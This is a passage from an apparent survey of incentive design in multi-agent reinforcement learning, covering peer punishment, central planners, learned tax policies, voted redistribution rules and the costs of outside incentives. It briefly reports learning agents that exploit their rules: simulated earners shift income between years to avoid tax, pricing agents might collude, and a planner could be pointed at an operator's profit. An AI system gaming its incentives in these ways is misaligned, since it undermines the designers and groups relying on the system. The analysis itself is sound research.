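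One alternative is to punish those who fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes this as a metanorm, a term from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Agents must notice who failed to punish, and punishing them is also costly, so agents could leave it to others. Another alternative is to choose rules by their effect on the group. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an evolutionary search over rules for language-model agents produced costly peer punishment. Agents that deliberated about their own rules never proposed it in 30 runs, preferring penalties that the system would administer.

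### Costly punishment without a bonus

Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic that earlier methods reward the punisher. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), the punisher loses some of its own reward and receives nothing in return.

Each APC agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt it most. The network gives every possible action a probability, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of actions. The agent then punishes in proportion to the harm:

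intensity = probability of the action taken / highest probability of any action

If the punishment has intensity w, the punisher loses wc and the target loses wδ, where c and δ are their losses from a full punishment. The agent starts by punishing every defection it observes. It then punishes less often if the co-player doesn't defect less, so that it doesn't keep losing reward by punishing an agent that never responds.

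In a public goods game where five players each contribute 1 or nothing and the group triples the total, a contribution returns 0.6 to the contributor. If all four others punish a defector fully, contributing is better by:

0.6 − 1 + 4δ

This is positive when δ exceeds 0.1. The cost of punishing doesn't appear because an agent incurs it whether or not it contributes. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully with fines of at least 0.3, at every cost tested up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the cost was 0.4 or less.

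APC also earned the highest total environment reward in the Coin game and in versions of Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and a foraging game with 12 agents. It needed an accurate predictor. With an untrained one, the total in the Coin game fell from 24.6 to almost zero.

APC removes the bonus for punishing, but its agents cannot learn whether to punish. They punish according to a formula, just as LASE agents use a formula to give gifts, and the learned policy controls only their ordinary actions.

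The comparison methods give more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues gave ordinary learners a punishing action, and these learners failed to solve any of the four larger games, as the race between punishment and cooperation would suggest. However, one of the failed methods used separate networks for acting and punishing, and trained both to maximize the group's environment reward. Agents with that goal face no dilemma, and similar agents did well in Kong and colleagues' tests. Their failure here suggests that poor training may explain some of the results.

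Agents could also punish through their ordinary actions. For example, competing pricing agents might keep prices high because they have learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested this in Q-learning agents by matching them with a program that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Of 2,048 trained agents, 77% undercut the program within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The paper concludes that the agents had not learned a rule of retaliation, so high prices alone are weak evidence that agents have learned to punish.

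Opponent shaping could give agents a selfish reason to punish, even when punishing lowers their own reward. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier for LIO, suppose that each unit of penalty reduces the punisher's reward by a third of a unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising the penalty for defection by 1 increases the punisher's reward in the next episode by 0.2, the same as an equal increase in the reward for cooperation. The punisher's expected loss is (1 − q)/3, where q is the probability that the co-player cooperates. The punisher therefore gains after a single update if q is above 40%, even if it bears the full loss. LIO agents cannot learn to do this because Yang and colleagues ruled out penalties.

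Tang and colleagues tested LOLA agents with a punishing action. These agents learned to clear snow in Snowdrift, though more slowly than APC agents, and in the Coin game they partly learned to leave each other's coins alone. The study had no matching group of LOLA agents that could not punish, so it is unclear how much the punishment contributed.

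## How does a central planner compare with incentives among peers?

An agent needs a motive to give up some of its own reward in order to reward or punish its co-players. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the job to a central planner, which takes no part in the game and learns to raise the group's total reward. All the incentives then depend on that one agent and on whoever decides what it should maximize.

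### Following the players' next update

Baumann and colleagues built a planner for matrix games. It observes the players' actions and adds a reward or penalty of up to 3 to each player's payoff. Like a LIO agent, the planner has to allow for the delay before incentives take effect, so it predicts each player's next update. If player i follows its gradient with learning rate ηᵢ, its parameters change by:

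Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here Vᵢ is the player's expected environment reward and Vᵢᵖ is the extra reward it expects from the planner. The planner tries to raise V, the sum of the environment rewards, as it will be after all players have updated. For small updates, this is roughly V + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢV. The planner's parameters θₚ affect only the extra rewards, so it updates in the direction:

Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ∇ᵢV

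The factor in brackets is how much the planner can change player i's next update, and ∇ᵢV is how much that change would help the group. The planner's objective also includes a small penalty for the size of the extra rewards.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each player started with a 25% chance of cooperating and learned for 4,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000. The table shows the final probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs:

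| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates gradients from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once the players usually cooperated, it switched to penalizing defection, which by then took less intervention. The total it handed out in rewards and penalties fell towards zero, but the players returned to defection without the threat of a penalty. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game, so it lasted without the planner.

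The redistributing planner's Stag Hunt result has a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, which is what seven near-perfect runs and three complete failures would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works poorly here because it cannot make mutual defection worse for both players. But moving a reward of slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The planner therefore seems to have failed in some runs because it had trouble learning the right transfers.

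Estimating gradients from play also made the planner give more in incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it handed out 3.31 per round on average, compared with 0.77 when it had exact values.

### A planner for longer games

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiachen Yang, Hongyuan Zha, and three colleagues, presents MetaGrad, a planner for larger Markov games. Yang and Zha also helped develop LIO, and the paper describes MetaGrad as its centralized counterpart. A neural network sets the incentives based on the state of the whole environment and all agents' actions. As in LIO, the agents update their policies and play a second episode, and the planner differentiates through those updates.

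The main difference is whose reward counts. A LIO agent tries to increase its own environment return, while the planner in Escape Room tries to increase:

J = (all agents' environment returns in the second episode) − (total incentives)

This can give the planner either a weaker or a stronger incentive than a peer to reward cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a peer gains 2 when its co-player cooperates, but the planner's net gain is only 1 because the co-player loses 1.

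In larger groups, the planner usually has more to gain than a peer does. In the four-player public goods game, a peer gains 0.4 from each token another player contributes, while the planner counts the group's net gain of 0.6. With the same multiplier and 16 players, the peer would gain only 0.1, but the planner would still count 0.6. Because the planner counts everyone's benefit, it has no reason to wait for someone else to provide the incentives.

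A peer may also reward behaviour that harms the group. If an action raised the peer's return by 2 but lowered the acting agent's return by 5, a peer using LIO could still gain by encouraging it, provided that incentives counted little against its own return. The planner would discourage the action because it lowers the total return by 3.

In Escape Room, MetaGrad could add up to 2 to an agent's reward for each action. With five agents, two of which had to pull the lever, it reached the best possible score of about 26. The three agents that left received 10 each. The planner gave each puller slightly more than the 1 it lost, which left the pullers with almost nothing. Sharing the gains more evenly would not have improved the planner's objective, which counted only the total reward. MetaGrad also solved a version with ten agents, five of which had to pull the lever.

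A planner that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run had the random seed used to tune its settings. In the two-agent game, Baumann and colleagues' method learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable, so the researchers stopped it after 6,000 episodes. In two-agent Cleanup, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. With the planner that used ordinary reinforcement learning, both agents competed for apples and did badly.

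### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes. Their simulated world, Gather-Trade-Build, has four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Building a house earns an agent 10 to 30 coins, depending on its skill. Each agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with its labour, and every action takes some labour. The most skilled agents learned to buy materials and build houses, while the others mostly gathered materials and sold them.

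Each episode covers ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. At the end of the year, the environment collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the agents, so taxation doesn't change the total number of coins.

In one set of experiments, the planner maximized productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

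equality = 1 − [N/(N − 1)] × Gini

This is 1 if all N agents have the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all. In other experiments, the planner maximized the agents' average utility, with more weight on the poorer agents.

The planner can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, without differentiating through the agents' updates, because the agents observe the tax rates and can learn to respond to them within an episode. Training is still unstable because each change in taxes alters what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first. They then introduced taxes with a maximum rate of 10%, gradually raised that maximum, and kept the planner's choices highly random at the beginning. This let the agents learn to handle many tax rates before the planner started to optimize the taxes.

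The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate τ at each income level in a simplified economy:

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that the welfare measure puts on incomes above that level, and a describes how incomes are distributed there. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly an agent's income responds to the share the agent keeps. With G = 0.5 and a = 2, the formula gives a rate of 22% if the elasticity is 0.87, but about 8% if it is 3.

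In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula and achieved about the same welfare. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, it scored 8% higher than the formula on weighted utility and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents on a similar map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trade. The formula assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect the others. But when the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the best builder bought fewer materials, and the poorest agents earned less from selling them. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. The researchers compared the planner with the formula at the best value they found.

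High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving work, and therefore income, from one year to another. This lowers their total tax when a higher bracket has a lower rate. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 120 coins every year pays 88 in tax over two years. If it earns 240 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 72.

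The learned schedule had a similar shape, with the highest rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and the lowest on either side. Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under rates modelled on the US federal income tax, which rise with income. The learned taxes still produced higher welfare than the federal rates.

The MetaGrad paper reports a less favourable result for its own version of the AI Economist's method, using a smaller map, episodes a tenth as long and four runs per method. Even with staged training, the AI Economist's method did not outperform the federal tax rates. Without staged training, MetaGrad outperformed both, mainly by raising productivity, although incomes were less equal than under the federal rates. With staged training, welfare fell abruptly in one of MetaGrad's four runs.

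One MetaGrad run also shows that a planner can raise measured welfare temporarily with taxes that later reduce productivity. By episode 1,300, it was taxing skilled agents so heavily that everyone had nearly the same income. Measured welfare peaked because equality had improved and agents had not yet learned to work less. Productivity then fell until about episode 8,900, and recovered as the planner changed its taxes. A planner that looks only one update ahead can easily make this mistake, because equality improves before productivity falls.

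The ranking of tax schedules also depends on how the designer measures welfare. The Saez formula always did better than the federal rates on weighted utility, but often did worse on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking assumes agents can respond only in the ways the model includes. In Gather-Trade-Build, for example, they can delay income but cannot hide it or leave the economy.

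### Putting the rule to a vote

A planner can also learn from what people say they prefer. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an investment game based on the public goods game. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. The experimenters multiplied all investments by 1.6, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back.

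The researchers compared their learned rule with three others. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the money equally. The *libertarian* rule returns 1.6 times what each player invested. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they invested.

Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and invests 5, while the others have 4 each and invest all of them. The rules would return:

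| Rule | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player gets back less than it invested. This may explain why, in the first experiment, poorer players learned to invest more under this rule but the richest did not.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to win the votes of these simulated players. They tested its rule on new participants, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process. In the final tests, participants played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted for the one they wanted to use in another paid round.

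The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the last contest, voters had no reliable preference when inequality was high. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule took account of how much each player could afford to invest, but it returned almost nothing to players who invested less than about half of their coins. It therefore punished free-riders without other players having to pay for a sanction.

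Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players that maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped investing, which left everyone with less to share. In a direct vote, 57.2% of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour, though they had no clear preference when everyone started with the same amount.

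In the last experiment, Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with human judgment. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the money themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new participants, 63.3% preferred the learned rule. Players in these games could decide only how much to invest, so the votes do not show whether they would have preferred to reward and punish each other.

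Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review work on learned auctions, taxes and redistribution rules. They warn that results from simulated agents are only as good as the model and its fit to real data. The rule trained on reward-maximizing players performed poorly, which supports this warning. It also suggests caution about applying the AI Economist's tax rates to people, since its simulated workers are reward-maximizing learners too.

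### Inferring the incentives from good outcomes

All of these planners start with a measure of success, but turning that measure into rewards for individual agents can be hard. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) infers the rewards from examples of how groups cope with disruption. Its main test uses two agents and a tree with 16 apples in an 8 × 8 version of Harvest.

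The researchers score each recorded episode on four indicators: how much each agent has eaten, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is, and how long agents go between meals. They compare each indicator with its level in an undisturbed episode, both as conditions worsen and as they recover. They then combine the indicators using a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst result. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25, for example, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.57.

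The method then learns a reward function that gives higher totals to episodes with higher scores. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared agents that used only their individual rewards, only the learned rewards, or both. Agents that used both sustained cooperation and maintained performance under disruption, and the apples ran out less often.

This approach fixes the incentives before the final training, so no planner keeps adjusting them. The learned reward also depends on the state of the environment rather than directly on who did what, so it can encourage agents to keep the group in good condition without singling out the agent that caused a problem.

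### Planner against peer

The methods differ in what they maximize, what they observe and where the incentives come from:

| Method | What it maximizes | What it observes | Source of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIO peer | Its own environment reward, minus a weighted cost | Its own view and co-players' actions | Created from nothing |
| Baumann and colleagues' planner | Total environment reward, minus a small cost | All players' actions | Created from nothing, or redistributed |
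| MetaGrad in Escape Room | Total environment reward, minus incentives | The full state and all actions | Created from nothing |
| AI Economist | Equality times productivity, or weighted utility | Incomes, possessions and trades, but not skills | Taxes |
| Voted redistribution rule | Simulated players' votes | Starting coins and investments | Players' investments |

Planners and peers have been tested in some of the same games, but these tests do not compare them directly. Yang and colleagues tested LIO in two-agent Escape Room and in Cleanup on a 7 × 7 map, and MetaGrad was later tested in both. Each method came close to the best result, which leaves little room to distinguish them in either game. The MetaGrad experiments did not include LIO agents. The scores also use different scales. The best total in two-agent Escape Room is 9 for LIO but about 8 for MetaGrad, because MetaGrad's total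 subtracts the incentive.

Several studies of peer incentives include a central controller. Christoffersen and colleagues, for example, compared contracts with a controller that chooses all the agents' actions to maximize their joint reward. A planner has a harder task, because it can change only the rewards of agents that continue to learn for themselves.

A planner usually sees more of the environment than a peer does, but this may not always matter. Zheng and colleagues found in pilot runs that showing their planner the map made no difference. Knowing how the agents learn is harder. Baumann and colleagues' planner and MetaGrad both use the agents' internal parameters in their main experiments. Both groups note that a planner could instead estimate these from behaviour, but Baumann and colleagues left testing this to future work. Yang and colleagues did test LIO agents that modelled their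 co-players, but only in Escape Room.

Whether a planner is practical depends partly on where its incentives come from. Taxes and the voted rule move resources the group already has, while a planner that creates rewards needs outside funding once they have real value. Allowing the planner only to redistribute rewards had little effect in Chicken but reduced cooperation in the other two matrix games.

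When Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner, the agents went back to defecting, which is the clearest evidence that a planner can be a single point of failure. In Phan and colleagues' test of a token protocol, by contrast, the group still cooperated more than ordinary learners after one of four agents left. This fits the argument that spreading incentives among peers makes a system more robust, but the tests are not equivalent, because Baumann and colleagues removed every incentive in a matrix game, while Phan and colleagues removed one participant in the Coin game.

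The risk that someone will abuse a planner's power has been argued but not yet demonstrated. Baumann and colleagues' update rule doesn't require V to be the group's welfare. If the operator set V to its own profit, the planner would use the same calculation to steer the players towards whatever earned the operator most. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the system's results. They call for inspectable code and full transparency in any real application.

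A vote gives the people affected some control, but it doesn't necessarily protect a minority. The rule that Koster and colleagues trained on reward-maximizing players was also meant to win votes, and it won them by neglecting the richest player. That player could respond by refusing to invest, which also hurt the majority. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can avoid tax only by earning less or changing when they earn, and a player whose rewards the planner adjusts directly cannot refuse.

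## What does cooperation bought with incentives cost?

The cost of funding incentives with real money would depend on what the agents do while they are still learning and once they cooperate.

### The bill when both cooperate

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual numbers cooperate in every round. The game gives each of them −1, so together they are 2 better off than under mutual defection. The table shows what several incentives add to this.

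| Incentive | Reward each agent learns from | Outside funding per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each player promises the other 1.5 for cooperating | −1 | 0 |
| MATE with a token of 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A planner gives each cooperator 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| DRIVE | −1 | 0 |
| A planner threatens to fine defectors 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The mutual payments cancel out. Two MATE agents that cooperate each record two extra tokens, although the game still gives each of them −1. If someone had to back these tokens with money, they would pay 4 per round for cooperation worth 2 to the players. They could not pay less by using a smaller token, because 1 is already the minimum for this matrix.

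A threatened fine reduces nobody's reward as long as nobody defects, but agents that explore will sometimes defect. Suppose each agent defects by accident in 5% of rounds, and its co-player responds by giving up 1 unit of reward to take away 3. Each fine then lowers the pair's total reward by 4, so the pair loses an average of 0.4 per round, a fifth of what it gains by cooperating.

### What an outsider has to pay

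Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out the least an outside party can spend to bring about a given outcome. The party can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, and it assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. An outcome has a *k-implementation* if some set of promises leads such players to it and the party then pays at most k in total.

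For a single outcome z, the lowest possible price is:

k(z) = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, z₋ᵢ is what the others do in the desired outcome, and the maximum is over all of player i's actions xᵢ. The price is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. The party has to pay each player that gain when they all do what it wants. It can promise any amount for other combinations of actions, since the players will not choose them.

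In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the party must pay 2 in total for mutual cooperation. It promises each player 1 if both cooperate, and slightly more than 1 to a player who cooperates alone. Cooperating then gives a player the same payoff as defecting if the other cooperates, and a higher payoff if the other defects. Both players cooperate, and each ends up with 0 after the payment.

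The party never has to pay the compensation for cooperating alone, so what it pays depends on greed (T − R) and not on fear (P − S). It pays 2(T − R), and the players' environment rewards rise by 2(R − P). With the usual numbers, both amounts are 2, so a party that valued the players' rewards as much as its own money would only break even.

The party has to pay because it cannot impose fines. If it could, threatening to fine defectors slightly more than 1 would produce the same outcome at no cost.

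### Promises that never fall due

The formula gives a price of zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium, because no player can then gain by deviating alone. In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, for example, hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −6. If the party promises slightly more than 7 to anyone who hunts alone, a lone hunter gets slightly more than 1 in total, so hunting is better than foraging whatever the other player does. Both players therefore hunt, and the party pays nothing because neither hunts alone.

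Monderer and Tennenholtz give a similar example with two agents choosing between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast one is worth 6 to an agent who uses it alone and the slow one 4, but sharing a provider halves its value to each agent. The party promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now always does better with the fast provider and the second with the slow one, so they choose different providers and the party pays nothing.

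Both examples work only if the party can observe what the players do and the players believe it would pay. If players in the Stag Hunt thought there was only a 50% chance of payment, the party would have to promise slightly more than 14 instead of 7.

But a larger promise can also tempt players to collude if they fully trust it. A pair that stages a lone hunt gets 1 − 6 = −5 before the payment, compared with 4 for hunting together. Any promise above 9 therefore makes the staged hunt profitable if they split the money. The promises of 10 in the service example create the same problem, because the two agents would collect 16 together if both chose the fast provider, instead of 10. Promises slightly above 1 and 4 would have been enough to make them choose different providers without this risk.

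The party also needs to know the players' payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a game in which a player privately learns which of two situations it is in. In one, the party has to pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. In the other, it has to pay at least 1 more for the second than for the first. The party sees the player's action but not the situation, so no payment can work in both.

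Incentives cost more with learning agents than the theory predicts, because these agents try actions that a rational player would avoid. If two agents in the Stag Hunt each start by hunting half of the time, one of them hunts alone in half of all rounds, and the promise that is free in theory costs about 3.5 per round. If they later learn to hunt together but each still forages at random in 5% of rounds, the cost falls to about 0.67 per round.

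### The cheapest incentive in a population

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) studies the cost of incentives when players learn by imitation. Each player sometimes compares its payoff with another player's and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if the other player is doing better. The *intensity of selection*, β, measures how strongly the payoff difference affects this choice. An outside institution either adds θ to every cooperator's payoff or subtracts θ from every defector's, and pays θ for each player it rewards or penalizes.

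To have cooperation at least a fraction ω of the time in a population of N, the institution needs an incentive of at least:

θ₀ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / [(N − 1)β] − δ

Here δ is a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's, which is negative in a social dilemma. One of Duong and Han's examples has three players. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 1.8, so δ is −1.9. With β = 1, the institution needs an incentive of 2.32 to get cooperation 70% of the time.

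Duong and Han prove that rewards cost the institution less than punishments when the incentive θ is below −δ, and more when it is above. Defectors still do better below this point, so there are usually few cooperators to reward, while above it there are usually few defectors to punish. The formula also implies that getting agents to cooperate more than half of the time always requires an incentive above −δ, so punishment should cost less for an institution with that aim.

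The difference is small in the three-player example, where the expected total cost is 31.6 for rewards and 30.2 for punishments. But these totals cover only the time when the population contains both cooperators and defectors. If the institution had to keep rewarding players after everyone cooperated, it would pay Nθ each generation, while punishment would cost nothing.

A larger incentive can also cost less overall. When β, which measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff, is 10, the smallest incentive that achieves 70% cooperation in the same game is 1.94, and the expected total cost of rewards is 26.4. Raising the incentive to about 2.16 lowers the total to 25.6, because one strategy takes over sooner and the institution can stop paying. When β is below about 5.75, a larger incentive always costs more.

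*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) extended the analysis to games in which the advantage of defecting depends on how many others cooperate. For a population of 50 playing the medium-risk Stag Hunt, the paper's formula gives an incentive of about 3.1 per hunter to have everyone hunting half of the time. If the players in the same game were rational, a sponsor could promise to pay anyone who hunted alone, and the promise would cost nothing. The institution in the paper pays more because it rewards every hunter, including those with a partner, and because its players copy successful players instead of reasoning about what is best.

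Both studies assume that the institution already has a budget. Duong and Han point out that deciding who contributes to it is a social dilemma too.

### Counting what the players lose

An institution spends resources to punish players, and the punished players also lose reward. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) accounted for both in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* by measuring welfare as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending.

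The Prisoner's Dilemma that Nguyen and colleagues study has four strategies. Two are simply to cooperate or to defect, without rewarding or punishing anyone. *Social rewarders* cooperate and reward other cooperators at a cost to themselves, while *social punishers* cooperate and penalize defectors, also at a cost to themselves. A reward changes total welfare by its impact on the recipient minus its cost to the giver, so it directly increases welfare only if the impact is greater than the cost. A punishment always directly reduces welfare, by the cost plus the impact. Both results follow from how the incentives are defined and don't depend on simulations.

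For example, if sending an incentive lowers the sender's payoff by 0.6 and changes the recipient's by 3, a reward raises their combined payoff by 2.4 and a punishment lowers it by 3.6. Punishment can still raise the combined payoff over time by changing behaviour. In the payoff matrix, a defector and a cooperator together earn 5 per round and two cooperators earn 6, so a punishment that converts the defector makes up for the 3.6 loss after four rounds of cooperation.

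Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each playing with four neighbours and copying those who did better. Punishers increased cooperation more than rewarders did, but rewarders increased welfare more. The welfare result depends on the recipient gaining more than the giver gives up, as in the experiment where people could pay 4 to give someone 12. If the two amounts were equal, the reward itself would not directly add to total welfare.

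The incentives also had to be strong. At a cost of 0.6, cooperation almost disappeared when the impact was 0.4 or 1, whichever cooperative strategies the institution rewarded. With an impact of 3, cooperation lasted better, especially if the institution rewarded the punishers. Rewarding players who cooperated without punishing had little effect and sometimes made things worse.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that institutions should support players who provide incentives, not ordinary cooperators. This may partly reflect the size of the subsidy, which was 1, while a player gained 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Under Duong and colleagues' formula, a large population without a grid would need a subsidy of about 1.5 for cooperation to become more common than defection. Testing larger subsidies would show whether ordinary cooperators are a poor target.

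### What the agents have to know and compute

The methods also differ in how much information and computing they need:

| Method | Information about co-players | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Gifting action | None | Exploring at least one more action |
| MATE | Messages from neighbours | Exchanging tokens at every step |
| Action market | Whether they took the named action | Exploring many possible offers |
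| LIO | Their parameters, or enough data to model how they learn | A second episode and gradients through their updates |
| MetaGrad planner | All actions and, in the main tests, all parameters | The same as LIO, for every agent |

An incentive method with few requirements can still be hard for agents to learn to use. A gifting action is easy to add, but ordinary learners rarely discover a good use for it, and an action market gives each agent many more choices to explore.

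Phan and colleagues argue that most peer incentive methods rely on global information, which makes them hard to use in large groups. With their method, MATE, agents need only their own rewards and their neighbours' messages. But if every agent is a neighbour of every other, a group of N agents may send up to 2N(N − 1) messages per step, which is 24 for four agents and 264 for twelve. Limiting messages to agents in view reduces this number.

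Finding a token that works can also take many training runs. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, note that MATE requires no additional training but relies on manual tuning. In their version, agents adapt the token by sharing signals about whether their situation is improving and penalizing themselves in response to inequality. It learned faster than MATE in a test with four agents.

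LIO needs more computation because the giver differentiates through the recipient's update. If the giver's incentive function and the recipient's policy each had 10,000 parameters, the full matrix of derivatives linking them would have 100 million entries. Yang and colleagues avoid building this matrix by having the software differentiate a single loss.

Central planners can face similar demands. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) notes that earlier gradient-based methods often needed second derivatives of the game or information about how its equilibrium would shift with the incentives. Its rule uses each player's *externality*, the difference between what an action costs the group and what it costs the player. The planner does not need to know the player's entire cost function or how the player learns. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the co-player's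 reward by 2, so an incentive equal to the externality would be 2, more than the 1 needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

Agents may also not need to see each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. These estimates feed into a built-in concern for others, such as an aversion to inequality.

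This was enough for cooperation in three games. In a five-agent Escape Room, where three agents have to pull the lever, the best of these agents and the agents that saw the true rewards both reached the maximum total of 17. In five-agent Cleanup, the most productive group used true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing. Inequality-averse agents that used estimates collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. True rewards also led to the highest total in Commons Harvest. The estimates were poor in that game, partly because a penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned.

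The method works most directly if all agents value the same things, but it was still useful when two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others did. However, cooperation collapsed when the inequality-averse agents could see only part of the map, because their estimates of each co-player's likely future earnings misled them.

Agents still need access to each other's observations and actions during training, and companies might be as reluctant to share these as they would be to share rewards. The agents also don't reward each other, because the designer builds in their concern for others. Mohamed and colleagues did not test whether the same reward model could help an agent decide how much to reward a co-player.

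### When paying is worthwhile

An agent that pays a co-player to cooperate in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 and has to give up slightly more than 1, so it profits in every round where the payment changes the co-player's choice. In larger groups, the benefit may be too spread out for any one player to profit from paying alone. In the four-player public goods game, a contributor loses 0.6 on each token and each of the others gains 0.4, so at least two of them have to share the payment to profit from it. With 16 players and the same multiplier, the contributor loses 0.9 and each of the others gains only 0.1, so at least ten have to share it. Each of the ten would rather let the others pay, so a contract, a tax or a planner is most useful in this situation.

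The total cost also depends on whether the payments can stop. In Stag Hunt, Baumann and colleagues' players kept cooperating after the planner was switched off, so temporary incentives can have a lasting benefit there. If a promise to lone hunters cost the sponsor 3.5 per round for 100 rounds, two players' gains from hunting together instead of foraging would match that 350 after 175 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents return to defecting without incentives, so outside rewards have to be worth their cost in every round.

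Punishment is most worthwhile when agents learn quickly and then interact for a long time. People's earnings followed this pattern, rising with punishment over 50 rounds but not over 10. Suppose two agents in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, and each gives up 1 to take 3 from the other. Together they lose 8 per round to punishment, while cooperating would gain them only 2 per round, so they would need 80 rounds of perfect cooperation to make up for 20 rounds of mutual punishment. If each agent still defected by accident in 5% of rounds and the other punished it, they would need about 107 rounds.

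## Can the same channels serve coercion, extortion and bribery?

An agent that can raise or lower a co-player's reward can use that power to benefit itself at the co-player's expense. Whether an incentive leaves the co-player better or worse off depends on what would have happened without it, which philosophers call the *baseline*.

### Offers and threats

Most philosophical work on coercion builds on a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. This work concerns conditional proposals, in which one party's action depends on whether the other complies. To tell a threat from an offer, philosophers usually compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

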